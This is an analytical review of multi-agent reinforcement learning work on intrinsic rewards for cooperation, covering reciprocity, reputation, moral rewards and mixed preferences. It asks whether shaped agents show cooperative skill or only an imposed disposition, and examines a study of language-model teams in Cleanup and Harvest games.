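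The claim is much less certain outside this game. In this game, the agents calculated their expected returns exactly instead of estimating them from play, and their strategies could remember only the previous round. In Coins, the harder test, Reciprocators faced only selfish learners and each other, so the opponent that had come closest to exploiting them was missing. Zhou and colleagues say they left out LOLA because the Reciprocators' learning rule breaks LOLA's assumptions, and MFOS because training it against Reciprocators would have taken too much computation.

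In Coins, the Reciprocator does well against selfish learners. The selfish learner collected about as many coins as before but came to pick up mostly its own, and both players earned a positive return. MFOS, by contrast, mainly reached the coins before the selfish learner did. When two Reciprocators played each other, each earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in earlier results for a version of LOLA that has to model its opponent.

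Reciprocators may exploit partners that cooperate predictably. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where agents learned from sampled games, a Reciprocator's cooperation with a selfish learner rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that once the partner's cooperation becomes predictable, it no longer raises the Reciprocator's return above what the algorithm already expects. The balance stops growing, the game's own reward dominates, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner then defects more often, which makes its actions informative again and restores the reciprocal reward.

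The same reasoning suggests that, against a partner that always defects, the algorithm would come to expect the defections and stop adding them to the balance, but by then the game's own reward would favor defecting anyway. A dependable cooperator has less protection, because the game's own reward favors exploiting it.

Reciprocators also need a lot of information. Each one observes the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. The experiments also had only two players. In a group of five sharing a polluted river, an agent can't reward one partner by cleaning without also rewarding the rest.

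### Reputation and a few fixed cooperators

Reciprocity of this kind works only if the same agents keep meeting. When partners change, an agent can instead rely on the reputation a partner earned with others. Anastassacos, García and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using groups of ten agents that met in random pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Each agent saw its partner's label, "good" or "bad", before choosing. A central rule gave a good label to agents that cooperated with good partners or defected against bad ones, and a bad label to all others.

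Under this rule, cooperating only with partners labelled good is stable once everyone does it. Mutual defection is also stable, because a good label brings no benefit if nobody acts on it. Selfish learners rarely reached the cooperative outcome, and at these payoffs the rule made almost no difference, although an evolutionary model of the same game had predicted about 70% cooperation.

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with good partners. Two such agents in a group of ten were enough to get the other eight to cooperate reliably. Those eight were selfish learners with no added reward, and most of them learned the same conditional strategy as the fixed agents. But adding fixed agents didn't produce the same shift when the central rule gave everyone a bad label regardless of behavior.

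Anastassacos and colleagues' other method was an intrinsic reward that mixed an agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get by playing against a copy of itself, which they call introspection. This reward has the same form as the moral preference in Alger and Weibull's theory, with κ as the weight on the imagined payoff.

Without labels, this reward would be easy to exploit. Cooperating with a defector gives an actual payoff of −1 and an imagined one of 4, while defecting gives 0 for both, so an agent with κ above 1/5 does better by cooperating. Labels help because the imagined partner has the agent's own reputation. If an agent with a good label defects against a bad partner, its imagined payoff against a good copy doesn't change. The agent can therefore refuse to help defectors without losing any intrinsic reward.

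Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. Some learners cooperated with partners labeled good and others with partners labeled bad, since the labels had no built-in meaning. A few fixed cooperators settled the matter. With an introspection setting of 0.6, Anastassacos and colleagues needed only 5% of the population to be fixed to get at least 90% cooperation. (Their formula and their discussion attach this setting to opposite terms, and they name both 0.6 and 0.8 as the best value, but any of these readings except 0.8 on the actual payoff puts κ clearly above 1/5.)

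The results were much weaker when agents also had to learn how to assign the labels. Even with half the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised this to 80%. This setup doesn't closely resemble open interaction with strangers, because the designer must supply half the population and give the other half a special reward.

None of the fixed agents was a defector, and every learner in the introspection experiments had the intrinsic reward. The experiments show that a few conditional cooperators can change selfish learners, but they do not show how an introspective agent would fare among partners that stay selfish.

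*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to agents that don't know exactly what game they are playing. Two players each have 4 coins to keep or contribute, and the game multiplies the contributions by a factor f before splitting them equally. At f = 1.5 this is a social dilemma, in which players end with 6 coins each if both contribute and 4 each if neither does. At f = 0.5, they end with only 2 each if both contribute, so they do better to keep their coins. Agents observe f with random error.

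Introspection suits this problem because the imagined payoff changes with the game. At f = 0.5, an agent would get 2 if it and its copy both cooperated and 4 if both defected, so the intrinsic reward gives it no reason to contribute, whereas a flat bonus for cooperating would. Orzan and colleagues report that uncertainty made agents much less cooperative, and that both reputation and introspective rewards restored much of the lost cooperation in social dilemmas and in games where cooperation was best for everyone.

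### Ratings that partners have to care about

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did away with the central rule. In their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), each agent learns one policy for playing the game and another for rating its neighbors. An agent rates neighbors in whatever way raises its own payoff, with a small penalty for disagreeing with others about the same neighbor. The reward for playing the game is

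r = β · r_game + (1 − β) · P · r_game

where P is the agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, and β is a weight set by the designer. An agent with a perfect reputation learns from its full payoff, and one with a reputation of zero learns from only a fraction β of it.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the game gives a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.37 for defecting on a cooperator. With these payoffs, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75 and defectors less than 0.1. A cooperator then learns from a reward of about 0.88 for each cooperative neighbor, compared with at most 0.75 for a defector, so the ratings remove the temptation to defect.

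The experiments used 400 agents on a grid, each playing with four neighbors. The table gives the final share of cooperative moves in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

| Method | Defector gets 1.1, lone cooperator −0.1 | Defector gets 1.3, lone cooperator −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation visible but not in the reward | 0.95 | 0.00 |
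| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Seeing reputations was nearly enough to sustain cooperation when the temptation to defect was small, but with a larger temptation, cooperation depended on reputation being part of the reward. Cooperators also formed clusters, where they mostly met each other and were harder for defectors to exploit.

All 400 agents in these runs used the same method, so the defectors were LR2 agents that had learned to defect. This matters more here than in most designs because a bad reputation shrinks only a defector's training reward, not the payoff the game gives it. An unshaped partner learns from the full 1.37 payoff however badly its neighbors rate it. Its neighbors could still lower that payoff by seeing its reputation and refusing to cooperate, but the results for visible reputation suggest that this threat works only when the temptation is small.

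A lone cooperator's payoff is negative, and under the formula a bad reputation makes that loss smaller in training. Praising an exploited cooperator therefore increases the training penalty for cooperating with defectors, which may provide some accidental protection against exploitation.

### When agents can't tell who contributed

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, tested what hiding identities does to cooperation in Cleanup. They gave agents an intrinsic reward that compares work instead of earnings:

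r = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is a running total of the agent's own cleaning that decays over time, and c̄ is the group average. The weight α, for cleaning less than average, was between 2.4 and 3.0, while the weight β, for cleaning more than average, was only 0.16 to 0.20.

One population of 120 agents trained with accurate information about how much other agents in view had cleaned, and another trained with heavy noise in that information. Their policies were then frozen, and the agents were tested in groups of five. The game was also played by 120 human participants, who either had different colors and could see everyone's contributions, or looked alike to each other and could see only their own.

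| Players | Group return, identifiable | Group return, anonymous | Cleaning steps, identifiable | Cleaning steps, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 604 | 339 | 422 | 299 |
| Humans | 1,227 | 982 | 396 | 337 |

Human episodes were twice as long and had different settings, so the rows aren't comparable. Within each row, anonymity reduced both cleaning and earnings. Agents and humans were also more likely to take turns cleaning the river when they were identifiable. Taking turns spreads the work more evenly than having a permanent cleaner.

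Hughes and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that anonymity should not affect earlier rewards such as inequity aversion, because those depend on the distribution of earnings and not on who earned what. But their own formula doesn't use identities either, only the agent's own cleaning and the group average. The noise in the anonymous condition makes that average unreliable, so the drop from 604 to 339 may reflect a poor reward signal as much as an inability to recognize free riders. The human participants, by contrast, could lose track of who was who.

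Every agent in these groups had the reputation reward, so the experiment doesn't include selfish partners. The reward formula gives some idea of how an agent would respond to them. In the identifiable condition, the average agent cleaned in about 84 of 1,000 steps. If one agent kept this up while the other four never cleaned, its penalty for exceeding the group average would be about 0.4 per step, or around 400 per episode. An average agent earned only about 120 from the game. A reputation-seeking agent that was still learning would therefore probably stop cleaning among free riders. Because the reward makes the agent conform, it protects the agent from exploitation but gives it little power to improve a selfish group.

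### A bonus that depends on public signals

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* deals with a case where agents can't identify each other at all. Households choose when to run appliances, and electricity becomes expensive when too many choose the same time. In the simplest version, two households each have a cost of 1 if both keep their preferred time. If one moves, its cost is 1 + p, where p is between 0 and 1 and reflects the inconvenience, and the other's cost is 0. If both move, each has a cost of 2 + p. Both do better by taking turns moving than by never moving, if they care enough about future rounds.

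The intrinsic bonus uses only total demand and prices. An agent receives it when three conditions hold: it gave up some of its own advantage to lower costs for others, its own cost was below its recent average, and the population's cost was below average too. Giving up an advantage for a partner that never reciprocates doesn't meet all three conditions, so the agent isn't rewarded for being exploited.

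The paper examines partial adoption by giving the bonus to one of two populations. It models this with replicator dynamics, in which strategies with lower costs become more common, rather than by training agents. Adopters and non-adopters both ended up with lower costs than they would have without the bonus, but non-adopters gained more when players put little weight on the future.

The payoffs show how uneven the gain can be. The table gives a household's average cost when p = 0.5. The discount factor δ is the weight on each round relative to the previous round.

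| Household's experience | δ = 0.51 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither household ever moves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| They take turns, and it moves first | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| They take turns, and it moves second | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| It moves once, but its partner never does | 1.25 | 1.03 |

Adopters are more likely to move first. At δ = 0.51, moving first saves an adopter less than 1% and saves its partner almost half. The paper concludes that a cost-minimizing household should adopt the bonus whether or not others do. That seems right if nobody would adopt otherwise. But if a partner has already adopted and will move first, staying selfish costs 0.51 per round, while adopting too raises the expected cost to 0.75, because each is then equally likely to move first. At low values of δ, each household would therefore prefer that the other adopt.

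The last row is the worst case for an adopter that stops moving when its partner doesn't respond. The adopter loses something once and then goes back to its preferred time, which limits the damage from a selfish partner in a two-player game. This protection is less certain in a large market, because total demand can fall even if some households never move, and an adopter can't tell from the signal which households those are.

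### Mixing social preferences

Another approach is to vary the partners an agent trains with. McKee and colleagues did this in 2020 with social value orientation by giving the members of a population different targets for how rewards should be split. They express a split as an angle, which is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns the others' average, and 90° if the others earn everything. The agent's reward falls in proportion to the gap between the actual angle and its target.

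An agent's target angle determines whether it can be exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector produces an angle of 90°, and defecting against one produces 45°. An agent with a target of 45° therefore responds to cooperators and defectors much as an inequity-averse agent does. An agent with a target above 67.5° is closer to its target when it cooperates with a defector than when it defects, so it will keep cooperating if its preference for the target is strong enough.

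Hughes and colleagues, summarizing that work in 2025, report that groups with mixed preferences earned a higher collective return in Cleanup than groups with uniform ones. Variety may help because a few strongly prosocial agents start cleaning, which makes it worthwhile for others to learn the rest of the game. Prosocial agents in mixed groups also meet less generous ones during training. But the collective return could be higher even if the most generous agents do the cleaning while the others eat, and McKee and colleagues noticed agents that kept cleaning after their group had changed. To show that mixing protects anyone, researchers would have to report the extrinsic return for each target separately.

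### Moral rules as rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turns several ethical theories into intrinsic rewards and trains pairs of agents in repeated games. A utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological agent receives a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. The paper also defines rewards for two virtues, one for equal payoffs and one for kindness, which the agent receives for cooperating regardless of the result.

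The table shows what each rule favors in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the agent learns from the moral reward alone.

| Moral reward | Facing a cooperator | Facing a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Deontological | Cooperate | Indifferent |
| Equality | Cooperate | Defect |
| Kindness | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A selfish partner can exploit both the utilitarian agent and the kind agent indefinitely. The equality rule has the same strength and limit as inequity aversion.

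The deontological rule forbids betraying a cooperator but doesn't specify how to treat a defector. If the agent then picks at random, a partner that always defects averages 3 per round, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, while the agent averages 0.5. Adding even a small share of the game's payoff to the agent's reward would fix this, because the agent would then prefer to defect against a defector. A moral rule can therefore be much safer as a limit on self-interest than as the whole objective.

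The same three researchers applied the idea to a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned a small model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with deontological and utilitarian rewards. They report that this training could make the model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with simple payoff tables.

This is evidence that a language model can learn something more general than a response to one payoff table. But it isn't evidence that the model can cope with a new partner, because a utilitarian strategy that transferred perfectly to another Prisoner's Dilemma would be just as vulnerable there. The games also all had two players and two actions, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if it first had to work out which action counts as cooperation.

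### The reward or the training partners?

Agents may do well against selfish partners because of their reward or because they met defectors in training. The results for Reciprocators suggest that the reward is responsible. Two selfish learners often defect against each other and end up scoring −1.98 each. Giving just one of them the Reciprocator reward brought both scores to about −1.05. Exposure to a defector was the same at the start of training, so it can't explain the difference.

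Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment with fixed cooperators used no intrinsic reward. Selfish learners cooperated because their partners, together with the central rule, made defection unprofitable. In LR2, the comparison with visible reputations shows that the intrinsic reward was essential when the temptation to defect was large. But the reward applied to every agent that might defect as well as to those that defection might harm, so LR2 succeeded partly because there were no unshaped partners.

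Mixed social preferences are harder to interpret, because giving agents different rewards also changes whom each of them trains with. The same is true of Baker's random social preferences. Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of the training partners would take four groups of agents, one for each combination of training with or without the intrinsic reward and with or without defectors. Researchers would then freeze the policies, pair them with unfamiliar selfish agents, and compare the returns the frozen policies earn.

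The payoffs suggest that neither a suitable reward nor training against defectors would be enough alone. As with shared reward, training against defectors wouldn't teach a utilitarian agent to resist them. An agent with an equality reward has a reason to defect against defectors, but it may never learn to recognize them if all its training partners cooperate.

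## Do these results show skill at cooperating, or only the reward that was imposed?

Shaped agents that earn a high group return have usually learned something difficult, since their rewards don't specify when to clean the river or when to leave the job to another agent. But the added reward may have removed the conflict of interest that makes a social dilemma hard, so the agents may work well with partners that have the same reward and badly with partners without it.

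### Competence and disposition

An agent's disposition is what it tends to do, and its competence is what it can achieve. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with *w* = 1 is strongly disposed to cooperate but needs almost no competence, because cooperating gives it the higher training reward whatever its partner does. A selfish agent that has learned tit for tat in a repeated version shows competence instead. It gains nothing from its partner's payoff, but it can reach mutual cooperation with many partners, and a defector can exploit it only once.

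*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research field centred on the skills of cooperation, which include understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. The field "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given" and leaves the task of giving an AI system the right preferences to alignment research. Reward shaping changes agents' preferences, which this field sets aside.

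The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, similarly distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Its examples of propensities include valuing a certain idea of fairness and seeking social influence, which are close to what agents are rewarded for under inequity aversion and the influence bonus. It adds that some propensities, such as punitiveness, can help or harm cooperation depending on the context. In Harvest, the envious agent's fines did both, keeping the apples growing but wiping out much of the group's return.

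Some definitions of cooperative skill do not separate it from the disposition to cooperate. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) defines cooperative social intelligence as the ability to perform best where other agents share the same rewards. Training on shared reward creates that situation, so a prosocial group's self-play score would be a fair measure of cooperative social intelligence. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which tests language models on a variant of the board game Diplomacy, measures cooperative capabilities by how much social welfare the players achieve. An agent trained on social welfare would be tested on the same quantity it was rewarded for.

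*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* gives a more demanding definition, under which an agent has cooperative intelligence if it can achieve its own goals through mutual gains, in many environments and with many kinds of co-players. Its pattern of cooperation should resist non-cooperative strategies, stay stable where possible and change only for a better pattern. An agent that cooperates with everyone could do very well under the 2014 definition but would fail this one, because a defector that joined a group of such agents would earn more than any of them.

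### Has the agent only optimized its reward?

Suppose a designer trains five agents on the group's return, and the group's return goes up. On a deflationary reading, the agents have just increased the reward they were trained on, as every reinforcement learner does, and calling this cooperation adds nothing to the explanation.

This reading fits the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma best. An agent with *w* = 1 doesn't need to predict its partner, gain its trust, or even detect that it has a partner. Its task is much the same as choosing between two slot machines.

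Even highly skilled selfish players would not have kept cooperating in the one-shot game unless the game was changed. Dafoe and colleagues treat changes to payoffs as the work of institutions, and cite a conjecture by Fearon that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. On that view, the designer left only the easy part to the agents. But the designer did less than an institution would, because an intrinsic reward doesn't change what players actually receive.

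The view that these results show only the imposed reward is less convincing in a Stag Hunt, where the reward just selects an equilibrium that already exists, but it still partly applies. According to Dafoe and colleagues, moving to a cooperative equilibrium often takes more understanding than staying in one, because the agents have no experience of it working. Agents that keep hunting stag after the reward is removed have therefore shown that they can maintain cooperation, but not that they could have reached it without help.

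### What the reward leaves the agents to learn

A reward for the group's return specifies a goal but not a way to reach it. Suppose an agent in a seven-player game of Cleanup learns from the group's average reward, with a discount factor of 0.99. If its cleaning leads to one extra apple 50 steps later, that apple adds about 0.09 to the agent's discounted return when it cleans. An apple eaten immediately adds about 0.14. The credit assignment problem makes the small, delayed gain from cleaning even harder to detect. The agent has to learn that cleaning matters, and that it matters less when enough others are already at the river.

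Melting Pot's training scores suggest how much depends on this learning. In Clean Up, agents given the same shared reward scored from 37 to 189, depending on the learning algorithm. The difference therefore can't come from the reward, though some of it may be due to chance.

Systems unrelated to reward shaping provide similar evidence. *CooperBench* (2026) tested AI coding agents as teammates and found that they performed much worse together than a single agent with the same total workload. If a common task were enough for good teamwork, splitting the work should have reduced their performance much less.

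Another reply is that people have social preferences too. Dafoe and colleagues cite public-goods experiments in which people may contribute more when they have to decide quickly, which suggests that many cooperate by default and consider defecting only after thinking about it. Few would deny that someone who shares out of guilt is cooperating. If guilt is part of how people cooperate, a researcher studying how it affects a group has a good reason to build it into the agents.

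A reward is a legitimate model, though, only to the extent that it resembles people's preferences and is about as common among the agents as those preferences are among people. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimate, almost no randomly drawn group of five would consist entirely of people who feel strong guilt. An experiment with five equally guilty agents may explain how such a group would behave, but it is a poor model of a typical group.

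These arguments refute different claims. The deflationary argument is a good answer to the claim that shaped agents overcame the temptation to defect, because their training reward may have contained no temptation. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that they learned to coordinate on a difficult task. The difficulty of that learning refutes the claim that the reward alone explains the group's return, but it gives no reason to expect the agents to cope with a defector. The comparison with people answers the objection that cooperation driven by an intrinsic reward is fake, but it doesn't show how skilled the agents are.

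### When does failure against selfish partners show incompetence?

A low score is a sign of incompetence only if a better one was possible. Suppose each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The table gives the average total for three strategies against three kinds of partner, and the most any strategy could earn against each.

| Partner | Best possible | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Always defect |
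|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Plays tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Tit for tat earns 30 against another tit-for-tat player but only 9 against a constant defector. No strategy could earn more than 10 against a constant defector, and tit for tat falls one point short because it cooperates in the first round, before there is any evidence of how the partner plays. A researcher who saw only the drop from 30 to 9 might conclude that the strategy had failed.

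A score close to the best possible one doesn't prove cooperative skill either. Against a partner that always cooperates, constant defection earns the highest score, so an agent that earns 30 instead of 50 has passed up a chance to exploit its partner. Any comparison with this baseline therefore needs to include the partner's return.

A shaped agent may earn little from the game while doing exactly what its training reward favors. For example, two agents might each cooperate with a defector in the one-shot game and earn 0, when defecting would have earned 1. The first has *w* = 1, and its training reward is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it chose the action its training reward favors. The second has a guilt weight of 0.6, and its training reward is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it chose the worse action under both its training reward and the game's payoffs. It probably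 learned to cooperate with guilty partners and either didn't recognize a defector or hadn't learned how to respond to one.

The general version compares the agent with two ideal policies. Let G be an agent's extrinsic return with a given set of partners. The selfish ideal is the policy with the highest G, and the shaped ideal is the policy with the highest training reward. Then

G(selfish ideal) − G(agent) = [G(selfish ideal) − G(shaped ideal)] + [G(shaped ideal) − G(agent)]

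The difference between the two ideals is the cost of the agent's disposition, and the difference between the shaped ideal and the agent is the cost of its incompetence. For the agent with *w* = 1, the whole missing point is the cost of disposition, and for the guilty agent it is the cost of incompetence. (The cost of incompetence can be negative, since an altruistic agent that plays badly may keep more for itself by accident.)

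By this measure, Melting Pot's prosocial agents were at least partly incompetent when they kept hunting stag among hare hunters, because switching to hare would have increased even their shared reward. Their training explains why they failed to handle a new kind of partner, but they still failed.

### Language models without an added reward

*OpenSocialJax*, the October 2026 study that puts language models into versions of Cleanup and Harvest, avoids part of this problem. The instructions tell each agent that only the apples it eats count towards its score. No agent has a guilt penalty, an influence bonus or a share in the group's return, so an added reward can't explain any cooperation. Earlier training may still have disposed the models to cooperate, and the study doesn't try to separate that disposition from skill.

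Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. In OpenCleanup, they have to work out which pairs of tools clean which kinds of waste, and in OpenHarvest, which apples are worth the most and when. They can't communicate. The models' weights don't change during play, but each agent carries a short list of its own lessons from one trial to the next, so it can still adapt to its partners. Each condition used three random seeds.

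When all five agents were copies of the same model, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 earned the highest return in both games. They also shared the cleaning in OpenCleanup most evenly, as measured by the effective number of cleaners. This is 1/Σs², where s is each agent's share of the work, so it is 5 if everyone does the same amount and 2.5 if one agent does 60% and the others 10% each. The effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for nearly every model, including Claude. But Claude's teams kept cleaning almost as much in total and their returns held up, which suggests that the agents were specializing. GPT-6-Sol and several other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks more like free riding.

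The study then put five different models into one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the team's cleaning from trial to trial, while two of the other models almost stopped. Claude's return fell far below what it had earned among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

Claude's return was lower in the mixed team than in a team of five Claude agents, but that doesn't prove it was exploited, because the mixed team didn't have four other good cleaners. To judge that, we need to know what Claude would have earned in the same mixed team if it had cleaned less. The study's Schelling diagram, which compares cooperators with defectors, shows that a lone cooperator in OpenCleanup earns more than a defector in a group of defectors, because hardly any apples grow if nobody cleans.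 Cleaning may therefore have been Claude's most profitable option. If the other models would have taken over the work, though, it was a sacrifice. Rerunning the mixed team with Claude replaced by an agent that only harvests would help show which it was.

### Could anyone have saved the orchard?

In OpenHarvest, every team ran out of apples before the trial ended, but Claude's own teams lasted much longer than the others. They averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Restraint explains only part of this lead. Claude earned 0.84 points per apple and GPT-6-Sol 0.73, so their agents ate about 16 and 14 apples each. Roughly half of Claude's three-point lead over GPT-6-Sol therefore came from eating more apples, and the other half from picking them at a better time, which is at least partly skill at the game rather than at cooperating.

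In the mixed team, Claude's advantage disappeared. The orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the other models on their own, and Claude earned about the same as its partners. It still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving them to regrow. It wrote in its notes that "apples held back mostly go to others".

A conditional cooperator would do this, but so would a selfish agent that had learned that restraint doesn't benefit it. Claude's behavior among its own copies is some evidence of a cooperative disposition, because in the study's OpenHarvest diagram defecting earns more however many others cooperate. The evidence is limited, because the researchers made the diagram with another model, GPT-6-Luna, which they instructed to care either about the group or only about itself. Claude's restraint also weakened even among its copies after the second trial, when almost all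 the agents wrote that the others would strip the patches anyway. The five agents couldn't communicate, so they had little chance of restoring their confidence in each other.

*OpenSocialJax* concludes that one restrained agent can't protect a shared resource from four that deplete it, but its results show only that Claude didn't. An agent could also try to enforce restraint by zapping the others. In one run, Claude wrote that zapping a rival once or twice hadn't stopped it. A hit in OpenHarvest only sends the target back to a starting point and holds it for 12 steps, whereas a hit in the 2018 version of Harvest, where one envious agent was enough to restrain four others, took 50 points from the target. Claude might have failed because it didn't zap enough, or because the beam was too weak for any amount of zapping to work. If no policy could have kept the orchard alive, the outcome doesn't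 show that Claude lacked skill.

A best-response baseline would help to decide between these explanations. The study's only baseline is a scripted agent that eats apples as fast as possible, which is easy to beat and doesn't show how much better Claude could have done. Training an exploiter, as Melting Pot's designers did, would take a lot of compute here, because a full episode with four language models as partners can take 8,000 model calls. It would take less to put a few scripted agents in Claude's place, such as one that always harvests and one that zaps anyone who approaches a thinning patch. If any of them earned more than Claude, a better response existed, but if none did, a cleverer policy might still have worked.

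### What different tests would show

A combination of tests can separate skill from disposition, though no single test can. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* offers a useful design for mixed groups. In its resident tests, most of the group are copies of the agent under test, and in its visitor tests, most are other agents. An agent might be able to restrain a few defectors when its copies are in the majority, yet fail to fit in with a cooperative group that does things differently. In the contest that used these tests, the largest gaps appeared where agents had to persuade others or enforce norms, and Claude would have had to enforce a norm to save the orchard.

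| Test and result | Skill | Disposition | Conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaped partners:** high group return | Can coordinate with this group, if the game is hard to learn | Cooperates when its reward favors it | No evidence |
| **Shaped partners:** low group return | Poor, unless the reward itself favors a bad outcome | Unclear | No evidence |
| **Selfish partners:** keeps cooperating at a loss | Poor only if its own reward favored stopping | Unconditional, or a habit | Absent |
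| **Selfish partners:** stops cooperating | Can protect itself | Selfish or conditional | Possible, if it also cooperates with cooperators |
| **Mixed groups:** helps cooperators more than defectors | Can tell partners apart | Cooperative towards some | Present |
| **Mixed groups:** treats everyone alike | Can't tell partners apart, or can't act on the difference | Fixed, whether generous or selfish | Absent, or impossible in this game |
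| **Learning without the reward:** cooperation lasts | Has a policy that the game's own payoffs support | No longer needs the reward | Likely in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, unnecessary in a Stag Hunt |
| **Learning without the reward:** cooperation fades | No evidence against skill at coordinating | Depended on the reward | Absent, or too weak to deter defection |
| **Best-response baseline:** agent comes close to it | Does well for itself with these partners | Unclear, since it may be exploiting them | No evidence |
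| **Best-response baseline:** even the best response earns little | Can't be judged from the score | Visible only in what the agent does | Visible only in what the agent does |

Public goods limit what the mixed-group test can show. A clean river helps free riders as much as cooperators, so an agent that treats everyone alike may have no way to do otherwise. Pairing the same agent with each type of partner separately would show whether it can tell them apart. The test of continued learning also needs a substitute when the agent is a language model whose weights stay fixed. If researchers had instructed the model to care about the group, they could remove that instruction after the second trial, let the agent keep its notes, and see whether it continued to cooperate.
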